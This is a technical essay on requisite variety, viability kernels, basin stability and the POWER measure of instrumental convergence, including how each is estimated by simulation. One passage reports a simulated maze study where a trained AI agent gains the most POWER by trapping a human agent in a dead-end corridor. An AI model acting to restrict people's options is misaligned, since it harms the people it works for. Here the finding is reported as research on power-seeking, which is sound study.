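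Ashby usually measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. The variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses, here log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits. He uses the law to explain why higher organisms have sensitive skins and an instinct for play and curiosity, even though these expose them to more variety than they immediately need. Such an organism can use what it takes in as information to block other disturbances.

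Having enough responses is necessary but not sufficient, as Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022). A system may be able to respond differently to every disturbance and still respond wrongly.

### Many responses, few outcomes

Ashby then argues that perfect regulation makes complete control possible. In his first example, the second player has three responses to three disturbances, and each row of the table contains the outcomes a, b and c. The player can therefore force whichever of the three outcomes it chooses, every time. If this were true in general, any system robust enough to hold one target against all disturbances would also have the option of holding many others.

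The next table also satisfies Ashby's assumption, but gives a different result.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | b |
| 2 | c | a | c |
| 3 | d | d | a |

The player can still force outcome a every time, but no other outcome. After each disturbance, the player can choose only between a and one other outcome. If the outcomes are terminal states with independent uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 here and 3/4 in Ashby's table. It is still 2/3 in a larger table of the same kind with 12 disturbances and 12 responses, but 12/13 in a table with 12 different outcomes in every row. A system can therefore need a dozen responses under the law and still have only two outcomes to choose between in any one situation.

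A system that can hold one outcome despite disturbances can also hold many others when the outcomes lie on a scale and each response shifts them by a fixed amount. For example, a heating system that can hold a room at 20 °C in all weathers can usually hold it at 19 °C too. Control over many outcomes is less likely when each response is a specialised repair that fixes one fault and does nothing else useful.

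### Why passive damping escapes the law

Ashby's basic law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes unless the response changes. It applies to a fencer, who has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust differently. A tortoise's shell also protects against blows, but it doesn't fit the assumption because it reduces many different impacts to almost nothing without responding to any of them.

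Ashby extends the law to such cases. If an outcome can occur up to k times in each column, one response can deal with up to k disturbances. And if m different outcomes are acceptable instead of one, a response can deal with up to m × k of them. The number of responses needed is therefore at least

(number of disturbances) / (m × k)

A system that faces 12 disturbances and has one acceptable outcome needs at least 12 responses. Damping that merges the disturbances in groups of four reduces this minimum to 3. If damping merges all 12, one response is enough, so the system doesn't have to react at all. Accepting four outcomes instead of one also reduces the minimum to 3.

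One of Ashby's own tables shows how much repetition can help. It has five disturbances and four responses, but two responses are enough, because one produces the desired outcome for four of the disturbances and another produces it for the fifth.

Principia Cybernetica Web includes a term for such buffering in its version of the law. It rejects the often-cited claim that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the perturbations, using the counterexample of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. The bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet these two actions are normally enough to find a favourable place in quite a complex environment. The example also weakens the page's advice to maximise variety, because a system may be able to cope with new disturbances without new actions.

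Whether the law applies depends heavily on how one counts disturbances, which *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls the key assumption for applying the law to the real world. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam count two states of the environment as one unless they require different behaviour. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) notes that scale also matters, because a large control system need not respond to a microscopic difference in its environment. The air in a room has an enormous number of molecular arrangements, but a thermostat only needs to distinguish whether the room is too cold.

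Some disturbances call for large-scale action instead. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's example, an army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its environment but can move a large object only if the ants coordinate. While they are all pulling the object, they can't do most of the things they could have done separately. Robustness against one kind of disturbance can therefore reduce the variety available for responding to another.

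Counting also leaves out strength and timing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes both in requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. The paper distinguishes intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. A powerful heater whose settings never let it run at full power has less effective than intrinsic variety, and on the paper's account Ashby's law concerns effective variety.

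POWER is closer to the intrinsic kind, because it is calculated using the best policy for each goal. Changing the heater's settings can therefore make the system more robust without changing its POWER.

### Sets that a controller can hold

We can account for a controller's limited strength by asking from which states it can keep the system within acceptable bounds. Viability theory, associated with the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, starts with the case without disturbances. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) explains that the viability kernel of a set of acceptable states contains the states from which some choice of controls keeps the system in that set forever.

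The kernel can be smaller than the set of acceptable states. A car heading for a wall is undamaged until it hits, but past some point braking can no longer prevent the crash. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes such states, from which a system can avoid immediate failure but will fail within a finite time whatever it does. The paper's algorithm for finding the kernel removes actions that lead outside the current set, then removes states that have no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The remaining states form the kernel.

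*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) defines a set as a robust controlled invariant if some controller keeps the system inside it forever, from every starting state in the set and whatever allowed disturbances occur. The largest such set contains all the others.

Take a system that doubles its distance from 0 at each step:

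x(t + 1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The controller chooses u between −U and U without knowing the next disturbance w, which can be anything between −W and W. The goal is to keep x between −M and M.

First, the disturbance alone must fit into the interval. Even if the controller brings 2x + u to exactly 0, the next state can be as far away as W, so M must be at least W. Second, the controller must be able to hold the system at the edge. From x = M, its strongest correction brings 2x + u down to 2M − U, and the worst disturbance then adds W. The result has to be at most M:

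2M − U + W ≤ M, or M ≤ U − W

The controller can therefore hold the interval exactly when

W ≤ M ≤ U − W

Such an M exists only if U ≥ 2W. With U = 3, the controller can contain disturbances of size 1 by holding any interval with M between 1 and 2. It can't contain disturbances of size 2, which require U ≥ 4. If the system's only way to withstand these larger disturbances is an action that raises U to 4, it must take that action.

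*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) studies this kind of failure with a shrinking sequence of sets. The k-th set contains the states that a controller can keep within the constraints for at least k steps against any disturbance. Suppose x must stay between −10 and 10, and U = 3. For disturbances of size 1, the sets have bounds ±10, ±6, ±4, ±3, ±2.5 and so on, approaching ±2. For size 2, the bounds are ±10, ±5.5, ±3.25, ±2.125 and ±1.5625. The next set is empty, so no starting state guarantees five steps within the constraints.

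A system can recover from a single displacement much more easily than from repeated disturbances. If there are no further disturbances, a controller with U = 3 can return the system to 0 from anywhere strictly between −3 and 3. After one push from 0 to 2, for example, it can bring the state to 1 and then to 0. If a push of +2 comes at every step, the state instead goes from 0 to 2, 3, 5 and further away. Basin stability covers only displacements of the starting state. For disturbances that act over time, Krakovská and colleagues list other measures, such as intensity of attraction.

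### What the extra control is worth

Raising U from 3 to 4 adds options in the ordinary sense. If the goal is, with equal probability, to be as far right or as far left as possible after one step, the average attainable value rises from 3 to 4 in every state.

But the system can't use these options freely and still guarantee its target. With U = 4 and W = 2, the only interval it can hold has M = 2. Since the disturbance can span the whole interval, the controller must choose u = −2x exactly, so every state has only one permitted input. With U = 3, W = 1 and M = 2, the controller can choose any input from −1 to 1 at x = 0, but it must choose −3 at x = 2.

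Acquiring more control can also be risky. Suppose a stronger motor would raise U from 3 to 5, but installing it takes one step during which the system has no input. With disturbances of size 2, the new motor can keep the system within ±3 if it starts there. The system must be inside this interval after the installation, so its starting position x must satisfy 2|x| + 2 ≤ 3. Installing the motor is therefore safe only if the system starts within 0.5 of the origin. If it starts further away, the step without input may cause it to lose control.

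A sensor can substitute for a stronger motor. If the controller measures w before choosing u, it can cancel the disturbance directly, and the condition for holding an interval becomes 0 ≤ M ≤ U − W, which requires only U ≥ W. With U = 3 and disturbances of size 2, it can hold any interval up to ±1. In this example, measuring the disturbance halves the control needed.

Control theorists define different sets depending on what the controller knows. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) has separate definitions for disturbances that the controller can and can't measure. The discriminating kernel is the set for a controller that may respond to the disturbance. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* defines it as the states from which, for every disturbance, some input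 keeps the system in a given set over a given period. According to *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017), the controller knows the current disturbance in the discriminating kernel, but not in the related leadership kernel. The robust viability kernel in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) requires a single strategy that works in every scenario.

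Ashby shows that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second, so it needs 10 bits per second to tell which are present. Its optic nerve has 100 fibres that each carry 20 bits per second, or 2,000 in total, so a much smaller nerve would also meet the law's requirement.

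### A system that stays in bounds without control

Now let the distance from 0 halve at each step:

x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t)

This system has no input. If x starts between −2W and 2W, the next state is at most 0.5 × 2W + W = 2W away from 0, so x stays in that interval forever. If x starts outside the interval, it approaches the interval. This is true for any W, although a larger W makes the interval wider. The effect of each disturbance halves at every step, so even a large one eventually becomes negligible.

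Whether damping alone is enough depends on how far x is allowed to move from the origin. If W = 2, damping keeps x within 4. Keeping it within 3 also requires a weak input, and U = 0.5 is enough even if the controller doesn't know the next disturbance. No input of any strength can guarantee a tolerance below 2 unless the controller can measure the disturbance, because a single push can exceed that limit.

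### Options that serve the target

When a system needs spare options, they have to lead to its own target. Suppose an agent in state A can reach ten end states, including its target G, but has only one route to G. In state B, it can reach only three end states, including G, but has two independent routes to G. Each route fails with probability 0.2, and at B the agent can switch to the second route if the first fails.

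| Starting state | End states | Routes to G | Probability of reaching G | POWER without disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 10/11 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.96 | 3/4 |

The POWER values assume independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1. A has more POWER, but an agent that wants to reach G reliably should choose B, where the second route reduces the chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.04. The nine other end states at A don't help the agent reach G. In the model without disturbances, the second route doesn't add to B's POWER because it leads to an end state that the agent can already reach.

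Including the failures in POWER doesn't change the ranking. Suppose that every end state other than G has one route, that the agent learns which routes are open before it chooses, and that it gets nothing if all are blocked. POWER is then 0.886 at A and 0.708 at B. The result for G is the same as before, but G is only one of the goals in the average.

Each spare route also helps much less than the one before. The probability of reaching G is 0.8 with one route, 0.96 with two independent routes and 0.992 with three. If both routes at B cross the same bridge, and only the bridge can fail, the probability stays at 0.8.

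An improvement that helps on every route raises both robustness and POWER. For example, if a better vehicle halves the chance of failure to 0.1, the probability of reaching G rises to 0.90 at A and 0.99 at B, and POWER rises to 0.899 at A and 0.731 at B. Such improvements are the most plausible way for a system with a single target to gain options that would also serve other goals.

### Conditions for gaining control

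A system must gain control to be robust if the first four conditions below hold. The fifth condition concerns whether it will gain that control, and the sixth concerns whether its POWER will rise as a result.

1. The system doesn't already have enough control. A system that converges despite a certain set of disturbances needs nothing more for that set, unless its way of coping involves collecting fuel or tools first. This condition is likely to hold when a system enters a harsher environment or gets a harder target, and unlikely to hold for a thermostat in an ordinary room.
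2. The disturbances need active correction. Friction, thick walls and wide tolerances make this unnecessary in many physical systems. It is most often necessary when a system moves away from its target by itself, when the target is narrow, or when an opponent looks for disturbances that the system can't answer.
3. The system must withstand every allowed sequence of disturbances for a long time. Suppose that the doubling system has U = 3 and that each push is +2 or −2 with equal probability. It can't guarantee success, but if it starts at 0 and always steers as close to 0 as it can, it lasts 10 steps on average before it reaches a distance of 5, from which it can't return. That may be enough for a short task. Few real systems need an unlimited guarantee, though a long-lived one needs something closer to it.
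4. More control is the best available remedy. The system might instead measure disturbances, shield itself, move somewhere calmer or finish sooner. Which of these is best depends on costs and on what the system can do, so there is little reason to expect the same answer everywhere.
5. Some process selects the action that gains control. A planning agent can do this if it understands the threat, and a designer or natural selection can do it over a longer period. The ball in the valley has no such process, so it stays behind the barrier.
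6. The new control is useful for other goals. Energy, money and general-purpose tools often meet this condition, at least while the system is free to use them for something else. A spare route to G or a specialised repair mechanism mostly doesn't, and a system may give up POWER to obtain one.

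## Estimating the measures by simulation

The examples so far have few enough states to list, or equations simple enough to solve by hand. For a power grid or a robot, an analyst usually has to estimate the measures from simulated runs. This is easiest for basins, because the size of a basin is an average over starting states under one fixed rule. Reachable sets and POWER also require a search for the best inputs, which random sampling does badly. (Worked numbers without a named source are again calculated from the definitions.)

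### Sampling a basin

Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, give the usual procedure for estimating basin stability, the probability that a perturbed system returns to its target:

1. Draw N starting states independently from the chosen distribution of perturbations.
2. Run the system from each one until it is clear where it settles.
3. Count the number M of runs that end in the target.
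4. Use M/N as the estimate.

Each run is like the toss of a biased coin, so if the true share is S, the standard error of the estimate from N runs is √(S(1 − S)/N). With S = 0.3 and 1,000 runs, that is about 0.014. Halving it takes 4,000 runs. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so for the same S, a system with 200 variables needs no more runs than a system with two, although each run may take longer.

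Small basins need more runs if the relative error matters. When S = 0.001, a set of 1,000 runs misses the basin 37% of the time, and reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100,000 runs. The formula is also misleading when every run returns. It then gives an error of zero, because M/N = 1, but a system with a true basin stability of 0.997 returns in all 1,000 runs about 5% of the time.

### Boundaries too fine for the computer

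Besides sampling error, Schultz and colleagues list errors from approximations made in solving the equations and from rounding. Both can push a simulated run across a basin boundary, so that it settles on the wrong attractor. This rarely matters when the boundary is a smooth curve, because if the starting state is known to within ε, the share of starts with an uncertain outcome is proportional to ε. For a fractal boundary, the share is proportional to ε^α, where α may be well below 1. With α = 0.2, for example, cutting the uncertain share to a tenth requires 100,000 times the precision.

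To see how much this affects basin stability, Schultz and colleagues simulated a damped pendulum driven by a periodic force. It has four main attractors, two in which it keeps rotating and two in which it swings back and forth. Their basins are so interwoven that a point on the boundary of one can also be on the boundary of others. They truncated every number in the calculation to p significant digits, for different values of p up to 16. In a fixed set of 50 starting states, some led to different attractors depending on p. But with 1,000 starting states, most of the estimated basin stabilities stayed within one standard error of the most precise estimate, presumably because errors move runs out of each basin about as often as they move runs in.

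This fails for riddled basins, where every point in a basin has pieces of another basin arbitrarily close to it. Schultz and colleagues tested a map of the plane with three attractors whose basins are riddled. Estimates at lower precision differed from the estimate at 16 digits by up to 50% over a large region, and by up to about 20% in a smaller region that contained no attractor. Close to one of the attractors, the differences mostly stayed within one standard error, because that attractor's basin fills nearly all the space around it.

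The paper recommends repeating the estimate at a lower precision and comparing the change with the sampling error. Suppose 1,000 runs give 0.30 in double precision and 0.31 in single precision. The difference is smaller than the standard error of 0.014, so rounding is not a serious concern. If single precision gave 0.36, more runs wouldn't help, because they don't reduce rounding error. Both estimates should use the same starting states, since otherwise part of the difference would be due to sampling.

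### Several measures from one set of runs

Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025) show in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* that the same runs can be used to estimate several measures besides basin stability. Their software first locates the attractors. It then starts many new runs and records which attractor each one approaches, how long it takes to come close, and how far its starting state is from every attractor. These records can be used to estimate basin stability, the typical recovery time, the share of starts that recover before a deadline, and the smallest displacement that leads to a different attractor. The distribution of perturbations is used only at the end, to weight each run, so an analyst who is unsure which perturbations are likely can try several distributions without repeating the simulations.

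The measures differ in how many runs they need. With N runs, the error in estimated basin stability is proportional to 1/√N, while the smallest harmful displacement depends on a few starting states that sampling may never hit. The flower-shaped basin described earlier illustrates the difference, because its edge comes within 0.01 of the resting point. Suppose we draw 100,000 starting states from a square with sides of 5 around that point. The basin's share of the square is 0.191, and the estimate of that share has a standard error of 0.001. But there is only an 11% chance that any of the starting states lies outside the basin and within 0.02 of the resting point. In the other 89% of cases, the estimated smallest displacement is more than twice the true one.

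The formula above does not depend on dimension, but it applies only when the analyst wants the share of one known basin. Finding every attractor or tracing the basin boundaries requires covering the whole space. Morr and colleagues warn that mapping basins takes exponentially more starting states as the number of dimensions grows. Even in low dimensions, 100 random starts will miss an attractor with a basin share of 0.001 about 90% of the time.

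They also tracked the measures as conditions changed, using 100,000 starts at each step. In a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, the basin of the present strong circulation shrinks to nothing before that state disappears. In a model of predators and prey, the basin of the state in which both species survive is still substantial just before that state disappears. Accurately estimating that a basin is large therefore doesn't show that the state will survive a small change in conditions.

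### Reachable sets on a grid

Random sampling is a poor way to find a reachable set. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 and moves one place left or right at each of 20 steps. It can reach position 20 only by going right every time, and a random run has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of doing that. Even 100,000 random runs would have a 91% chance of missing that position.

Methods based on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation search for the best input instead. They describe the target by a function l(x) that is negative or zero inside the target and positive outside. Let V(x, t) be the lowest value of l that the agent can achieve exactly t seconds after starting from x. At t = 0 this is l(x) itself, and from then on

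∂V/∂t = min over u of ∇V · f(x, u)

Here f(x, u) is the velocity of the state under input u, and ∇V is the slope of V. The equation means that the best plan for a slightly longer time is the best first move followed by the best plan from the resulting state. If an opponent controls a second input, the minimum becomes the minimum, over the agent's input, of the maximum over the opponent's input. The backward reachable set contains the states where V is negative or zero.

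Suppose an agent on a line can move at speeds up to 1 and its target is the interval from −1 to 1, so that l(x) = |x| − 1. After two seconds, V is |x| − 3 for starting points more than 2 from the centre and −1 for closer ones. V is negative or zero from −3 to 3, which is correct because the agent can travel a distance of 2 in that time.

In most systems V has no such formula, so a computer stores its value at the points of a grid and updates them in small time steps. With 100 points per dimension and 8 bytes per point, the grid needs 80 kilobytes in two dimensions, 800 megabytes in four and 8 terabytes in six. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by 64. The usual solvers must then also halve the time step, so the work grows 128-fold. In their survey of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, Bansal and colleagues call the exponential growth with the number of dimensions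 the method's main challenge.

Each solution covers all starting states but only one target, like a column in the earlier table of starts and targets. The same solver can estimate average attainable value. If the agent receives the reward −l(x) at the final time, then −V is its optimal value from every starting state. Averaging −V over many reward functions gives a version of average attainable value for a fixed time horizon. This requires a separate solution for each reward function.

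### Sampling reward functions to estimate POWER

To estimate POWER, the analyst samples reward functions, finds each state's optimal value under each one, applies the usual subtraction and rescaling, and averages the results for each state.

When the optimal values are exact, the only error comes from sampling the reward functions. For state 1 of the five-state chain, in the limit γ → 1, the best of five uniform rewards has a standard deviation of 0.141, so with 1,000 reward functions the estimate of the mean, 5/6, has a standard error of 0.0045. Comparisons between states are more precise when both are evaluated on the same reward functions. The true difference between states 1 and 2 is 0.033, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.0068 with separate samples and 0.0029 with shared ones. Sharing requires no extra computation, because solving for one reward function gives the values of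 all states.

In large environments the analyst has to train a policy for each reward function instead of solving for the best one. Trained policies often fall short of the optimum, which makes the estimate too low on average, and sampling more reward functions doesn't correct this. The shortfall can also change the ranking of states, because learning is usually harder where there are more options. Suppose a learner always finds the better of the two options from state 4, but from state 1 it finds the best of the five end states only half the time and otherwise ends up in one at random. Its average score from state 1 is 1/2 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.667, the same as from state 4. If it did slightly worse from state 1, the estimate would rank state 1 below state 4.

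Stopping runs early has a similar effect. At γ = 0.99, a run of 100 steps leaves out 37% of the weight that POWER gives to future rewards.

The analyst can err in the other direction by relying on the learner's own predictions of its reward. Suppose two policies are each worth 0.5, and the learner independently overestimates or underestimates each by 0.1 with equal probability. The higher of the two predictions then averages 0.55. Testing the chosen policy in new runs avoids this error.

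An analyst can check the estimate against Turner's upper bound, which depends on how many states the agent could be in after each number of steps. For state 3 of the chain at γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.742. If trained policies scored 0.70 on average, the true POWER would lie between 0.70 and 0.742, apart from sampling error. When the gap is wide, the analyst can't tell whether the policies are far from optimal or the bound is loose.

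### POWER of one and two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, computed POWER in a maze with 31 open cells, using independent uniform rewards. For a single agent with γ = 0.01, POWER was highest where corridors meet. For agents that look further ahead, it was highest in central cells.

The first result is close to a count of reachable states. As γ approaches 0, an agent that can stay or move one cell has a POWER of 2/3 in a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 where three corridors meet. The second result is different, since the agent can eventually reach the same states from any cell. As on the two-way chain, central cells score higher only because journeys from them are shorter.

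Most of the study concerns two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learns a policy for each of its reward functions in a maze without the AI. The researchers then freeze that policy and train the AI against it, which gives the AI the advantage of adapting last. The human's POWER is therefore the average value of policies that were optimal without the AI, which makes it closer to the measure for limited agents than to ordinary POWER.

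The two agents' rewards were independent. In one comparison with γ = 0.1, the human stood in the same cell both times and had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor, but 0.653 when the AI was at a junction. Across all 961 combinations of positions, states that were better for one agent tended to be worse for the other. Harris and Suo then ruled out positions in which both agents occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 combinations. The correlations between the human's POWER and the AI's were:

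| Discount rate | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban weakened the conflict for short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, but strengthened it for far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and Harris and Suo saw this effect appear fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

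The negative correlations in the first column depend on how the model defines rewards. When the agents can pass through each other, the AI's position can affect the human's POWER only if the human's reward depends on where the AI is. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation across all 961 combinations would be exactly zero. The trapping result is stronger evidence of conflict because the AI physically takes away the human's options, though the result comes from a single maze.

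Harris and Suo computed only POWER. They didn't measure basins, although each pair of trained policies forms a fixed system whose basins they could have sampled.

### A robot that opens a door

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power adds up the chances of reaching each of many goals. They tested it in a small gridworld where a human wants to reach a certain cell but can't open the locked door in the way. A robot is rewarded only for increasing the human's power. It isn't told which cell the human wants, and it treats every open cell as a possible goal.

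The researchers first trained a model of how the human would pursue each goal. An untrained agent rarely reaches a goal, so they temporarily added a reward for getting closer, in a form that doesn't change which policy is best. The robot then learned its own policy using that model, with γ = 0.99 and an exponent of ζ = 2. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the human's way.

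Five runs in one layout show that the result doesn't depend on lucky training, but they don't test other layouts. Anyone repeating the experiment will also have to choose between two sets of training settings. Heitzig and Potham start the parameter that controls the robot's randomness at 1 in the main text and at 0.1 in the supplement, and end it at 5 in both.

The experiment computes only Heitzig and Potham's measure, and its task couldn't have distinguished that measure from POWER or a count of reachable states. Opening the door adds new cells to those the human can already reach. Suppose the number rises from 6 to 12. For a patient person who reliably reaches any chosen cell, POWER with uniform rewards then rises from 6/7 to 12/13, and Heitzig and Potham's measure rises by one bit. A robot trained on any of the three measures would have had a reason to open the door. To separate them,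 the experiment would have to give the robot a choice such as one between two certain exits and four uncertain ones.

### Asking people which room they prefer

In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) gave people almost exactly that choice. They define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that have not been announced yet, which is close to the idea behind POWER. They ask which state would leave someone best prepared to reach a random goal in a single step.

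The answer depends on what the person wants to maximise. The authors report proofs that three aims lead to three different counts:

- To maximise the chance of a guaranteed reward, count the next states the person can certainly reach.
- To maximise the chance of any reward at all, count the next states the person can possibly reach.
- To maximise the expected reward, count the distinct actions.

The last result is easy to check when no two actions can lead to the same next state. The best chance of reaching a particular next state is then the probability that the only action that can lead there does so. Each action's probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of these best chances over all next states equals the number of actions. Dividing by the number of possible goals gives the average attainable value for single-state goals one step ahead.

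In the experiment, 71 participants each made 132 choices between pairs of 3 × 3 rooms drawn from a set of 12. A gold coin would appear at random in one of a room's outer cells, and the experimenter would then pick the best available action. Some actions always led to the same cell, while others had several possible endpoints. For example, one room might have two actions that each lead to a different cell with certainty, while another has two actions that each lead to one of two cells with equal probability. The first room has two cells that can be reached with certainty, and the second has none but has four that might be reached. The coin is equally likely to be collected in both rooms, so expected reward gives no reason to prefer either.

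Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted a measure with an adjustable parameter ℓ. Values above 1 emphasise certain reachability, values below 1 emphasise possible reachability, and ℓ = 1 counts distinct actions. This measure best explained the choices of 50 participants and predicted over 80% of those choices correctly. A simple count of actions was best for 17 participants, and a model with a separate value for every room was best for the remaining four. About two thirds of the 50 favoured possible reachability, and one third favoured certain reachability. People who reported feeling more in control of their lives tended to have lower values of ℓ, but the researchers say this link needs more data.

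This experiment comes closest to a direct comparison because it compares an average attainable value with two counts of reachable states in the same rooms. But it covers only one step ahead, involves no basins, and tests which measure matches people's preferences. Most participants' choices departed from expected reward, which is evidence about the sense of control but doesn't make the count of possible states a better estimate of POWER.

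### A small experiment that would compute both

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compute POWER and a basin measure on the same system. A first comparison needs only five states. The table ranks the states in three variants of the earlier chain by POWER and by the largest discounted basin any policy can give them, using γ = 0.9 and single-state goals.

| System | Rank correlation between POWER and largest basin |
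|---|---|
| Moves to the right only | −1 |
| Moves to the right, plus jumps from states 2 to 5 back to state 1 | −0.11 |
| Moves in both directions | 1 |

The correlation can take either extreme value depending on which moves the agent can reverse, so a larger experiment should vary which moves are reversible. It could use the 31-cell maze and make different numbers of its passages one-way, from none to all, with 100 random arrangements for each number. In every arrangement, the analyst would solve 1,000 random reward functions exactly to get each cell's POWER. Searching forward from a cell along the passages would give its reachable set, and searching backward would give its largest possible basin. The experiment needs no learning and could run on an ordinary laptop.

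The analyst would also use the same solutions to test whether robust convergence leads to states with more options. They would run each optimal policy from all 31 cells, with occasional random displacements, and record how many runs end in that policy's most common resting place. They would then compare the POWER of that resting place with that of the cells where the runs began. If robustness led to more options, POWER would rise more, or fall less, under policies that bring more runs to the same place. The discount rate would have to stay well below 1, because in the limit as it approaches 1, POWER can't rise along any undisturbed path.

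Repeating the first part with trained policies instead of exact solutions would show how much imperfect learning lowers the estimates and whether it changes the order of the cells.
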